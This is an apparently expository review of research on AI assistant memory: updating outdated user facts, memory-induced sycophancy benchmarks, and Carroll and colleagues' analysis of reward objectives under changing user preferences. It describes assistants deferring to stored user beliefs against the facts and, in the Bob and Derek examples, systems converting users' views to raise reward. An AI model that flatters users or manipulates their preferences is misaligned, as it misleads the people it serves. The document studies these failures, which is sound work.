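Chao and colleagues tested five existing memory systems with the small model GPT-4o-mini, and only LightMem improved on the 8.7 per cent the model scored without one. LightMem, which groups and summarises conversations by topic and consolidates them later, scored 17.8 per cent. Mem0 scored 8.3 per cent and Zep 6.0. The comparison somewhat favoured the model without a memory system, because the researchers trimmed irrelevant conversations to fit the model's input limit and always kept the two that mattered.

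Chao and colleagues then traced where LightMem went wrong. It included the new evidence among the 20 memories it retrieved for 77.5 per cent of the direct questions and 67.8 per cent of the ordinary requests. Even when that evidence was retrieved, the model failed 56 per cent of the direct questions, 79 per cent of the ordinary requests and 99 per cent of the requests that assumed the old fact.

Much of the trouble began when LightMem stored the new evidence. The system compared each new entry with three existing memories. These included the old entry in 60.5 per cent of cases, but the system marked only 3.3 per cent of those old entries for an update. Together, these figures suggest that it revised the old entry in about one case in fifty. Otherwise it kept both versions. For the direct questions, the old version came first in the search results 88 per cent of the time.

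In one scenario, a user had moved from Seattle to Austin. The system correctly answered that she had moved when asked whether she still lived in Seattle. But when asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, it retrieved the old Seattle entry first and the best Austin entry tenth, and gave her advice about Seattle.

### CUPMem: deciding when the evidence arrives

Chao and colleagues responded with CUPMem, a prototype that checks which old entries are still valid when it stores new evidence, before anyone asks a question. Its memory has 33 slots in ten areas of life, such as health, work and transport. Some slots, such as the user's home city, normally hold one current value, while others, such as lasting preferences, can hold several.

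CUPMem works in three stages:

1. When a conversation ends, a language model extracts anything that bears on the user's current situation and proposes updates. It then judges the older entries these might affect. The possible verdicts match the four choices for an old entry: keep it, replace it, mark it as stale or mark the current value as unknown.
2. To find the older entries that need judging, CUPMem looks beyond the slot the new evidence belongs to. A language model predicts which other areas the change might affect, so that a broken leg leads from health to transport. A limited search of the remaining memory catches some entries that this prediction misses. Being on the list doesn't condemn an entry, since the judging model still decides.
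3. When the user asks something, CUPMem works out what the request takes for granted and checks it against those verdicts. Active entries can support the answer. Stale entries serve only as history, and a slot marked unknown stops the assistant from falling back on the old value.

Using the same base model, GPT-4o-mini, the prototype raised the overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent. Each cell below gives the score on co-referential conflicts, then the score on propagated conflicts.

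| System | Asked directly | Old fact assumed | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| LightMem with GPT-4o-mini | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem with GPT-4o-mini | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |

CUPMem improves most on requests that assume the old fact, which it checks for explicitly. It remains weak on ordinary requests, which make up most of what people ask an assistant. Its scores there are 32 and 43 per cent, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro with no memory system. Evidently, a small model doesn't always use correct entries when planning.

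The same team built the test and the prototype. They report that they fixed the slots before the evaluation and without using the test's scenarios or labels, but slots for home city, health and commuting suit a test full of moves, injuries and commutes. CUPMem also cost about 37 cents per scenario to run, against 2 cents for LightMem. The result is good evidence that deciding early helps with changes such as moves and injuries. It is weaker evidence that deciding early would help with opinions, which depend on one another much less predictably than commuting depends on health.

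### A newer model on the same test

Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, tested a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 5, on STALE. It answered from about 5,700 tokens of retrieved excerpts and scored 39.5 per cent, so a newer model with ordinary retrieval still missed most of these changes. The score isn't directly comparable with Gemini's 55.2 per cent, because Gemini read the whole history and a different model graded the answers.

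Sun and He then added a check on each draft answer. Their system lists what seems to have changed about the user, tests whether the draft depends on an old value, and rewrites the draft if it does. This raised the score to 73.6 per cent. An earlier version of the check, which didn't explicitly list changes from old values to new ones, had scored 68.6 per cent. Most of the improvement over that version came on ordinary requests.

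They also measured false alarms, which STALE doesn't. On a separate set of 277 cases, the earlier version caught 97.5 per cent of real changes but wrongly declared a fact outdated in 5 to 58 per cent of the cases without a real change, depending on the type of case. The later version cut false alarms to between 0 and 5 per cent, but it also caught fewer real changes, 87.5 per cent. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, the method brought no significant improvement.

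Before the system may act on a proposed change, ordinary code confirms that the quotations for the old and new values each come from a single memory entry and that the new one is later. In a test with deliberately faulty proposals, this check rejected all 900 with wrong dates, missing evidence or a broken chain of reasoning. However, it accepted all 290 in which the quotations and dates were in order but the later statement didn't replace the earlier one. For any stored record, software can fairly easily confirm that a user said two things in a certain order, but whether she gave up the first view when she said the second is a matter of judgement.

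### Dana's three entries

The invented case of Dana calls for that judgement. Suppose the assistant stored three entries about her in January: she works for a housing charity, she writes campaign letters against nuclear power, and she opposes nuclear power. In May she tells it she has a new job at the grid operator.

| Entry from January | After the new job in May | By September |
|---|---|---|
| Works for a housing charity | Replace with the grid operator and keep the charity as past | No further change |
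| Writes campaign letters | Mark the current value as unknown | Still unknown |
| Opposes nuclear power | Keep, with its January date | Mark the current value as unknown |

Only the change of employer follows from what she said. It resembles the Portland lease, since a new job normally ends the old one even if she doesn't mention leaving.

A broken leg stops someone cycling to work, whereas a job at a grid operator only makes public campaigning more awkward. Her employer may restrict what staff say in public, or she may go on writing her campaign letters in the evenings under her own name. The assistant shouldn't mark the letters as past on a guess. It can keep a dated record that she asked for help with them in January, because that will stay true whatever she does next.

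Her opposition to nuclear power doesn't conflict with the job at all, so in May the entry should stay.

Her three favourable remarks over the summer justify changing the record in September. The earlier calculation, which used invented numbers, put the probability that she now supports nuclear power between 0.35 and 0.83. That range is too wide to justify either continuing to treat her as an opponent or recording her as a supporter. The assistant should mark her current view as unknown and attach the January declaration and the three remarks, each with its date. It should also note which two remarks echo its own wording, because someone reading the entry later could not otherwise tell.

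A transition record such as "Opposed nuclear power, now favours it, after starting work at a grid operator" would state that Dana changed her mind and that her job was the reason, but she has never said either. The record would probably still have satisfied the GPT-4o check on TransMem's records, because it is specific and gives a plausible reason. Sun and He's code could also accept the quotations, since they would be genuine and in the right order.

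If she later explains that she was only repeating what colleagues say, the assistant can remove the mark and treat the January entry as current again. If it had overwritten that entry in the summer, its memory would contain only the mistaken entry.

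## Using the record in an answer without echoing the user

An accurate record of a user's views can still make an assistant's answers worse if the assistant treats those views as evidence. If the record shows that a user believes a certain diet cures migraines, the assistant can use that entry to predict what she will ask next or to see which claim needs a careful explanation. But the entry isn't evidence about migraines, so it gives the assistant no reason to tell her that the diet works.

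Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user when accuracy or the user's interests call for something else. It usually starts with something the user has just said. In memory-induced sycophancy, the view comes from memory, and the current question need not mention it. A user might ask in neutral words what helps with migraines and get an answer built around a diet she praised in March. She could not easily tell that someone else would have got a different answer. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *MemSyco-Bench* that the same stored view can also keep shaping answers across sessions.

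### Four checks on a stored item

Before a stored item affects an answer, the assistant can check four things:

1. **Is the item relevant to this request?** A taste for cheap travel bears on a trip the user is planning, but not on her pension. It also has a limited scope, since it says nothing about how her parents like to travel.
2. **Is it still current?** If the record shows the item as past or unknown, the assistant shouldn't build an answer on it.
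3. **Does the question have an answer that doesn't depend on the user's view?** The capital of Australia is the same for everyone, but the best film for her this evening isn't. Many requests mix the two. If she asks whether to take a job, the tax on the salary doesn't depend on her opinions, but the value of a free Friday does.
4. **Should the item affect the content, or only the style and examples?** Where the answer doesn't depend on her view, the item may still affect the vocabulary, the examples and the misunderstandings worth clearing up. The conclusion should stay the same.

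The third check guards against sycophancy. A stored belief about migraines is relevant to a question about migraines and may be up to date, so it can pass the first two checks.

### More agreement in personal advice

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested how a record of real use affects advice. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges asked a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini their everyday questions, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then chose ten posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all ten posters had behaved badly.

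Jain and colleagues had the posts rewritten so that any student might have sent them, and gave them to five models. The models received the posts with no context, a student's whole conversation, a memory profile distilled from that conversation, or unrelated conversations of the same length. GPT-4o then classified a reply as sycophantic if it didn't say or suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

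| Model | Sycophantic replies, no context | Change with the conversation | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The profile was a summary of the conversation, so it can't have contained more information about the student than the conversation did. Yet for three models it raised agreement far more. One likely reason is that the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user in the context. Two other results are consistent with this. Unrelated conversations raised agreement by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for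 Gemini and 15 for Llama, and how well a model understood a student's personality had no significant effect on agreement. The study is therefore good evidence that adding a memory profile can make advice more agreeable, but weaker evidence that knowledge of the user is the cause.

The sizes of these increases are uncertain. The regression has separate terms for men and for liberals, so each headline figure describes only the eight participants who were neither. The other groups didn't differ significantly, but in groups this small a sizeable difference could go unnoticed. GPT-4o's verdicts matched the majority of three human judges on 81.5 per cent of 300 sampled replies. Because the user was in the wrong every time, a model that blamed every user would have scored perfectly. The researchers couldn't test the memory features of commercial assistants directly, so they built the profiles with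 a simple method of their own.

The same students rated political explanations written by Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 Mini. For each of ten US topics, such as immigration and taxes, the model explained one policy the government could adopt, once with the student's conversation and once without. The student scored each explanation from 1 to 4 for how closely it matched her own views. Having the conversation made no significant difference on average. But explanations scored higher when the model could describe the student's politics very accurately than when it could infer nothing, by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

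That shift is harder to call an error than the one in the advice. A model could reasonably explain many immigration policies, and choosing one the student likes doesn't make the explanation false. Repeating that choice is a problem, though, because a student who asks about ten topics may see proposals from only one side. Jain and colleagues didn't measure whether this affects what users believe.

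### Stored mistakes and questions of fact

Errors are easier to count when a question has a known answer. Xiang and colleagues took questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, and asked a model each one twice, once alone and once after a remark in which the user recalled a familiar but wrong answer, such as that Gillette makes the best razor a man can get. With the remark, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 56.1 to 40.2 per cent, and the share of replies that endorsed the mistake rose from 24.3 to 52.3 per cent. This comparison isolates the effect of the remark well, but the remark came right before the question and in the user's own voice, so the test resembles ordinary sycophancy more than it resembles a belief resurfacing after months.

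Their main benchmark places the remark in an earlier dialogue of about ten turns and runs the dialogue through seven memory systems. On its factual questions, the same model scored 74.3 per cent without any history, 61.7 per cent when it read the whole dialogue, and between 56.3 and 63.4 per cent with the memory systems. Most of the loss came from giving the model the user's earlier remarks, whether or not a memory system had processed them.

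Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, found a much larger gap between reading a conversation and reading the memories extracted from it. Their benchmark, MIST, contains 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas with broad agreement about the right action. For each, language models wrote a conversation in which a user expresses a plausible misconception or a moral rule that favours the wrong answer. Bensal and colleagues counted how many questions a model answered correctly without context but switched to the answer the user's view favoured when given context.

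| What GPT-5.2 read | Switched, science and medicine | Switched, moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

GPT-5.2 rarely gave up a scientific answer, even with a misconception in memory, but it readily gave up moral answers. A model may interpret a short entry recording the user's moral rule as an instruction about how she wants to decide, which is more forgivable than taking her mistaken beliefs about chemistry as fact.

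Much of the problem seems to arise when the system writes the entry. Bensal and colleagues argue that extraction keeps the user's claim and drops whatever corrected it. When they had the assistant in the conversation challenge the user instead of supporting her, Zep's rate on the moral dilemmas fell from 24.8 to 15.7 per cent, while Mem0's fell only from 43.7 to 42.1. When the user went on to admit her mistake, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9 per cent. An entry that records a user's claim should therefore also record whether anyone corrected her and how she responded.

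The wording around the memories also affects sycophancy. In separate comparisons on the science questions, replacing the conversation with extracted memories multiplied sycophancy by 2.38 on average, and switching to the prompt that presents memories multiplied it by 1.84. The second result fits Jain and colleagues' suspicion about the instruction to personalise.

Users' correct beliefs influenced the models just as strongly. When the user in the conversation had been right, extracted memories changed 72 to 87 per cent of a model's initially wrong moral answers to the right one. The models largely followed the record, so their accuracy depended on what it contained.

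In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models a list of 4 to 16 memories followed by a question. In 200 of the samples, the question called for a neutral answer, but the memories included a belief or trait that might bias it. The median model failed on 97.8 per cent of those samples.

Pulipaka and colleagues used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a sample as failed if any one of three replies deferred to the user. That number therefore doesn't estimate how often assistants fail in ordinary use. When only a single reply is counted, the median failure rate falls to about 87 per cent, and the rate for GPT-5.2, the best model, falls from 59 to 36 per cent. The automated judge agreed with a human annotator about pass or fail in 78 per cent of 50 cases.

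The controls are more informative. Five models that received the same questions without any memories still failed about 30 per cent of the time, although the judge could see the memories and may have read agreement into some replies. When Pulipaka and colleagues swapped in memories from unrelated samples on 50 of the questions, failure rates fell from 59–100 per cent to 6–42 per cent. So here, unlike in the advice study, the failures depended mostly on what the memories contained.

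### Out of scope or out of date

Factual questions are one of five tasks in *MemSyco-Bench*. The others test whether a model applies a preference only within its scope, puts evidence ahead of a preference, follows the newer of two preferences, and uses a preference when it should. The table gives the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, first with the whole dialogue and then with two of the memory systems.

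| Task | Example | Whole dialogue | A-Mem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a fact | The user associates Australia with Sydney and asks for the capital | 61.7% | 61.1% | 63.4% |
| Respect a preference's scope | She likes the cheapest transport, but is now travelling with tired parents and someone has knee pain | 79.0% | 83.0% | 28.0% |
| Weigh evidence against a preference | She likes a familiar summarising tool, but another keeps figures in financial reports more accurately | 59.7% | 82.6% | 41.7% |
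| Select the valid preference | She used to dislike music theory and now wants to study chords | 77.7% | 73.4% | 56.9% |
| Use a preference | She likes slow, realistic dramas and asks for a film | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.3% |

A low score doesn't always mean sycophancy. With Mem0, 72 per cent of answers on the scope task were wrong, but only 21 per cent of all answers followed the preference too far. Mem0's short entries may have left out circumstances that the answer depended on, such as the knee pain.

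On the task with an old and a new preference, the model's main error was following the old one. It did so in 16.3 per cent of its answers after reading the whole dialogue, 41.4 per cent with Mem0 and 48.6 per cent with LightMem. The model answered 69.6 per cent of the questions correctly when Mem0 retrieved only the new preference, but only 55.6 per cent when Mem0 retrieved both.

An old preference can also persist in the incidental details of an answer. In one case, a user had attended workshops on the music of the Pacific Islands and later became more interested in Indian classical theory. The model recommended suitable Indian material, then offered to connect it to "your Pacific Island heritage". It had used an outdated interest and also mistaken workshop attendance for ancestry. Using a recorded item only in examples limits the harm it can do, but the item still has to be current and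 correct.

### What the remedies cost

Telling a model to be careful with a user's preferences can also make it worse at using them when it should. Xiang and colleagues added an instruction to use preferences only where appropriate and never to let them override evidence. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash read the whole dialogue, the instruction raised its accuracy on conflicts between preference and evidence from 59.7 to 91.3 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on requests that called for a preference from 60.3 to 43.3 per cent. Accuracy on these requests fell with six of the seven memory systems and baselines for which they report this comparison, including the whole dialogue. The much smaller Qwen3-8B, when given the whole dialogue, got almost every conflict wrong with or without the instruction.

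Asking "Are you sure?" after the answer was worse. When DeepSeek had the whole dialogue, its accuracy on requests for a personal recommendation fell from 60.3 to 15 per cent. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the question strengthens memory's influence, but their figures only partly support this. When the user's preference conflicted with evidence, accuracy fell from 59.7 to 34 per cent, but the share of answers that followed the preference stayed at about 40 per cent. The model seems to have abandoned good answers when questioned. Earlier research cited by Jain and colleagues found the same effect when users asked models this question.

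A system can instead filter memories before the model sees them. Pulipaka and colleagues tried admitting only memories whose meaning was close enough to the question. At their strictest setting, the average sycophancy failure rate fell from 88 to 14 per cent, but the failure rate on questions that needed a memory rose from 20 to 97 per cent, so the filter had in effect turned memory off. They also had a second language model choose which memories to admit. This reduced the rate at which memories from one part of a user's life intruded on another from 50 to 31 per cent, but left sycophancy nearly unchanged. A relevance filter will tend to admit a user's belief about the subject of the question.

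An instruction that separates these problems did better. Pulipaka and colleagues automatically improved a prompt by showing a model examples of failures. The resulting prompt asks the assistant to sort memories by relevance, and separately forbids it to treat a user's beliefs as facts. It gave one of the best balances they found between avoiding sycophancy and using helpful memories. They tuned it on 60 samples from their own benchmark, so it may do less well elsewhere.

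Bensal and colleagues propose changing the stored entries by including the assistant's side of the conversation when extracting memories, and by summarising the history instead of saving isolated snippets. They report that both changes lowered sycophancy on MIST without making the system worse at recalling facts. The model can still use a preference when a request calls for one.

Developers could also generate an answer without the stored view and compare it with the answer that uses it, as Jain and colleagues suggest. Different examples are probably fine, but if the version with memory reaches a different conclusion on a question of fact, the system should discard the memory's contribution. This method requires generating an extra answer and would miss a mistake that appears in both versions.

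### The case for reflecting a user's outlook

A user may reasonably want an assistant to take her outlook into account, because the answer she needs often depends on what she cares about. A comparison of electricity prices doesn't much help someone who thinks it wrong to leave dangerous waste to later generations, and an assistant that ignores her concern is choosing for her what matters. It is also condescending for an assistant to treat every conviction as a bias to correct, and people listen better when they feel understood. Jain and colleagues cite research in which agreeable behaviour increased users' trust in models that were otherwise less friendly, and they warn that removing all mirroring could remove empathy that users value.

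These are good reasons to fit the explanation to the user, but not to change the facts. An assistant can start with the concern about waste, use terms the user knows and acknowledge that the objection is a moral one, and still give the same figures it would give to a supporter of nuclear power. It shouldn't change the figures to gain the user's trust, because a user who trusts a wrong answer is worse off than one who doubts it.

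Emphasis is the harder problem, because an answer can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. One test is to imagine the same request from someone with the opposite view. The two answers may differ in order, length and examples, but any fact that could change a reasonable person's decision should appear in both. Deciding which facts those are still takes judgement.

### Three briefings for Dana

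In the invented case of Dana, the September record includes her job at the grid operator and marks her view of nuclear power as unknown. Suppose the town meeting is about whether a nearby reactor should run for another twenty years. The assistant could write the briefing in three ways.

| | Slanted to her January view | Slanted to her apparent new view | Accurate and suited to her |
|---|---|---|---|
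| Opening | Accidents and waste | Low emissions and steady output | What the town has to decide |
| Cost | Overruns at newly built reactors | The plant is already built, so its power is cheap | Estimates for repairs and for replacing its power |
| Waste | There will be more, with no permanent site for it | The volume is small | How much more, where it would go, how long it stays dangerous |
| Her job | Ignored | Treated as a sign that she is in favour | A reason to skip the basics of the grid and explain how reactors age |

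Even if every statement in the first two briefings is true, the overruns at new reactors are weak evidence of the cost of keeping an old one, and the small volume of waste doesn't show how long people must guard it. Each briefing would also leave Dana unprepared even if the assistant had guessed her view correctly. As an opponent, she would bring a cost argument that any engineer in the room could refute, and as a supporter, she would have no answer to the first question about waste.

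The assistant can write the third briefing without knowing which side she is on. It uses her job to decide what to explain, and leaves her employer out of the text because she may hand copies to other people. Her preference for letters under a page doesn't determine the briefing's length, because a briefing has to cover more than a letter. Whether it is acceptable to leave more waste to later generations is a question of value, so the briefing should present it separately from the estimates, as a question for the town to decide.

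If Dana asks for the strongest case against the extension, the assistant can write it, as it did with her campaign letters in January, provided the claims are true. She would know the text gives only one side because she had asked for that. But she might mistake a slanted briefing for the whole picture and present it that way at the meeting.

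## Choosing which of a user's views to serve when they conflict

An accurate briefing can serve Dana whichever side she is on, but some requests force an assistant to choose between two of the same person's views. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat well. She tells it to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Even with a perfect record of both instructions, the assistant must disobey one of them.

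The case is harder if the assistant can change what Alice wants. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that she is more satisfied when it soothes her worries about her health than when it encourages good habits. It would then help her eat badly without guilt, and she would end up content. The Alice who first asked for help might be horrified, so her later approval doesn't show that the assistant served her well.

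### A model in which the user's wants can change

Engineers often describe a decision made in steps as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action, and the world moves from its current state to a new one with a certain probability. A reward function scores each step. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score over a set number of steps, called the horizon.

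The standard model has one reward function that never changes. Carroll and colleagues propose a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩, in which it can change:

- S is the set of states of the outside world, such as whether a meal is on its way to Alice.
- Θ is the set of outlooks she could have. Each outlook θ covers everything that affects how she scores an action, including her beliefs and moods as well as her preferences.
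- A is the set of actions open to the assistant, such as placing an order or refusing.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s when she has outlook θ, leads to state s′ and outlook θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score she would give that step if her outlook were θ.

In this model, an action can change what Alice wants as well as what she gets. Each outlook has a score for every step, so the model can represent what she thinks today about events that will happen after her views change.

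A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it gives the highest expected total when R_θ scores every step, including steps at which Alice has another outlook. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every outlook she could reach. Alice's situation is ambiguous if her earlier outlook favours refusing every order and her later one favours placing them. Treating her outlook as one more fact about the world doesn't remove the ambiguity, because if we use a single rule that scores each step by her current outlook, we have already assumed that her current outlook is the one that counts.

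### Bob and the conspiracy content

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and would prefer never to see any, even if he later came to believe them. If he did become a believer, he would want to see them all the time. At each step, an AI system either shows him conspiracy content or does nothing. If it shows him the content, he becomes or remains a believer. If it does nothing, he keeps his original view or returns to it. His scores for a single step are as follows.

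| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original view | 10 | −100 |
| Bob's view as a believer | −100 | 100 |

The scores for doing nothing come from a personal trainer example that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical to Bob's. The best policy never shows Bob the content if judged by his original view, but always shows it if judged by the believer's view, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

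Suppose the system scores each step by the view Bob holds at the time. Showing him the content at every step loses 100 at first, while he still objects, and gains 100 at each later step. Over n steps the total is 100n − 200, compared with 10n for doing nothing. Doing nothing scores higher over two steps (20 against 0), but showing the content scores higher over three (100 against 30), so the system makes him a believer. One table in the paper puts the switch at two steps, which would require a score of zero or less for doing nothing. In both versions, a short horizon is enough for the system to prefer changing Bob's view.

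Scoring every step by the view Bob held at the start protects him only if the system learns what he wants before he becomes a believer. In that case, it never shows him the content. If he is already a believer, the best policy is to show it to him indefinitely. If he then drifted back to his original view and asked the system to stop, it would convert him again, because it would still be scoring each step by the believer's view. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his wants from time to time may not free him, since he will still be a believer at each check if the system has kept him one.

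Lock-in can also stop a person from trying something new. In a cooking video game that Carroll and colleagues describe, a player likes delivering finished dishes, but she enjoys putting onions in pots more each time she does it. A robot helper that judges outcomes by her initial preferences has an incentive to keep her away from the onions, even when using one would raise her score in the game.

Serving a user's initial view can mean changing the user into someone who rejects that view. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, whether or not it would make him happy. If his assistant motivates him to become one, he will hate it. The best policy according to his initial ambition is still to push him into poetry and keep him there, although he would then give every step a score of −10.

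### Eight ways to decide which view counts

Whether an assistant influenced someone depends on what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues define a policy as influencing a person if, compared with doing nothing, it changes how likely she is to go through a particular sequence of outlooks. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it has this effect. The definition includes side effects, so an assistant can influence people without planning to.

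They then compare eight objectives. In the table, r(t, θ) is the score of step t under outlook θ. The person starts with outlook θ₀, has θₜ at step t and ends with θₙ. P₀ is a probability calculated as if the assistant did nothing. Σ sums over all the steps, and each objective maximises the expected value of its sum. Bob starts with his original view.

| Objective | What the assistant maximises | Bob | Derek |
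|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r(t, θₜ) | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | Σ r(t, θₙ) | Converts him | Pushes him until the last step |
| Initial reward | Σ r(t, θ₀) | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ of P₀(θₜ = θ) × r(t, θ), added up over every θ | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r(t, θₜ), using only policies that don't influence him | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
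| Myopic reward | r(t, θₜ), one step at a time | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | Σ r(t, θ*), for one chosen outlook θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | No single sum; the policy must meet two conditions | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

**Real-time reward** rewards the assistant for making people easier to please, even though the person living through a moment seems the right judge of it. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but once influenced, she scores them at 25 and 20. She prefers inaction under both outlooks, yet over three steps inaction earns only 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. They also prove that, in a model with two outlooks and no way back from the second, this objective will always favour the change over a long enough horizon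 if the average score after the change can be higher than any average available without it.

**Final reward** relies on hindsight, since people often understand their interests better later. But it ignores every earlier objection, so converting Bob scores higher even over a single step, at 100 instead of 10. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew discusses the same weakness in a test that judges nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options, by whether people approve afterwards. As L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein pointed out, people may approve only because the nudge changed their values.

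Carroll and colleagues suggest that final reward resembles a standard way of training chatbots, in which raters compare finished replies and developers reward the kind the raters prefer. A reply that wins a rater over by flattery then counts as good. This analogy depends on simplifying assumptions about the raters, but it offers one explanation of why such training can produce sycophancy.

Bob's lock-in and Derek's misery show that **initial reward** doesn't remove the incentive to change a person's mind, even though changing it can't improve how she scores things. **Natural shifts reward** tries to avoid lock-in by using the outlooks she would have had without the assistant, which lets her grow, but only as far as she would have alone. It doesn't help Derek, who would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so the assistant still acts on it.

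**Constrained real-time reward** forbids the assistant from influencing the person at all and, within that limit, has it try to please them at each moment. This protects both Bob and Derek, but it would also rule out a tutor who makes a pupil enjoy mathematics.

**Myopic reward** prevents the assistant from planning beyond the next step, so it can't accept less reward now to make the user easier to satisfy later. But some kinds of influence raise reward immediately. Clickbait gets a click right away but loses the user's trust over time, and a myopic system ignores that later loss. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. However, a longer horizon lets a system gain reward from slower kinds of influence, such as building a habit, so no horizon protects against every kind.

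With **privileged reward**, developers pick one of the person's outlooks, perhaps the most considered one, and score everything by it. This works if they pick well, and in Bob's case most people would choose his original view. But the formula doesn't specify which outlook to pick, and even a respectable one can lead to a bad outcome, as Derek's ambition does.

**ParetoUD** considers only policies that are unambiguously desirable, meaning that every outlook the person could reach gives them at least as high an expected total as doing nothing. Among these, the assistant picks a policy that it can't improve for one outlook without making it worse for another. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Her possible future selves disagree about which career is better, but both would rather she chose either than stayed stuck, so the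 assistant may encourage her towards either. For Bob, any conversion would be worse by his original view, so the assistant does nothing.

### How much depends on the examples and the baseline

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either permits influence the user wouldn't want or is too cautious to be practical. They say this is a reason to doubt that a simple solution exists, but they don't claim to prove that none does. An example with one invented person can show that an objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users.

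The result for Bob does not depend much on the size of the numbers. If he scored the first step of his conversion at −1,000, real-time reward would still favour converting him once the horizon reached 13 steps. He could score that step even lower to counter longer horizons, but the believer could then raise his own scores, and the model has no rule for who should stop first.

The choice depends on a moral judgement that the scores don't capture. In the personal trainer example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. She doesn't want the AI trainer to nudge her into exercise, but once she has exercised, she has energy and is glad of the nudges. Her scores are the same as Bob's. Many people would say the trainer may nudge Diana but the recommender shouldn't convert Bob, yet a rule based only on the scores must treat them alike.

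This is Carroll and colleagues' best argument, because it applies to objectives beyond the eight they compare. But the two cases look identical only because the model leaves out how each change happens. Conspiracy content gives Bob false beliefs, whereas exercise needn't mislead Diana about anything. She may also want to be someone who exercises, even while she resents the nudge. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model to let people score changes in their own outlook, which could represent that wish. They doubt that developers could capture everything that matters in such scores, which seems right. That is a reason to give an assistant information beyond the scores, though it doesn't settle how well the assistant could then choose.

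Their evidence of excessive caution is weaker. They rated the best policy for each objective in five examples, and never rated the policy for constrained real-time reward or ParetoUD as undesirable. They object that these objectives usually recommend doing nothing, but in Bob's, Derek's and Diana's cases the only alternative is to influence the person. A real assistant can also correct a spelling mistake or find a train time, which almost any later version of the user would welcome. Taylor's case shows that ParetoUD can recommend action when such options exist. The worry about caution is stronger for tutors and therapy chatbots, which are useful largely because they change people.

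The assumption that an assistant can do nothing causes more trouble. Natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all use doing nothing as their baseline, as does the definition of influence. The other five objectives don't, so dropping the baseline wouldn't fix their failures. Social media researchers have compared a platform's recommendations with a chronological feed, with random recommendations and with no platform at all, and these comparisons give different answers about how much effect the platform had. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

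For Alice, the outcome depends on the choice of baseline. If doing nothing means not placing the order, earlier Alice already gets what she asked for. Placing the order would be worse by her standards, so ParetoUD forbids it. If doing nothing means that Alice has no assistant, she opens a delivery app and orders the meal herself. Placing the order is then no worse than the baseline by either view, but a refusal that stopped her from ordering would be worse by her later view, so ParetoUD would forbid that refusal.

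Carroll and colleagues are somewhat reassured that people help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to combine those wishes. But such help still relies on some idea of what is good for the friend.

### What it could mean to serve Alice's interests

The simplest answer is that Alice's interests are whatever she prefers now. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* discusses a related position, the present-aim theory, on which a person should act on her present aims without giving special weight to those she will have later. Carroll and colleagues see initial reward as its nearest equivalent, perhaps with the assistant making a new plan at every step. An assistant that planned only once, when Alice first asked for help, would keep refusing to place the order, while one that planned again whenever she spoke would place it. Planning again leaves her in control of her own life, but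 it makes her first instruction useless, because she gave it for exactly the moment when she would want to withdraw it.

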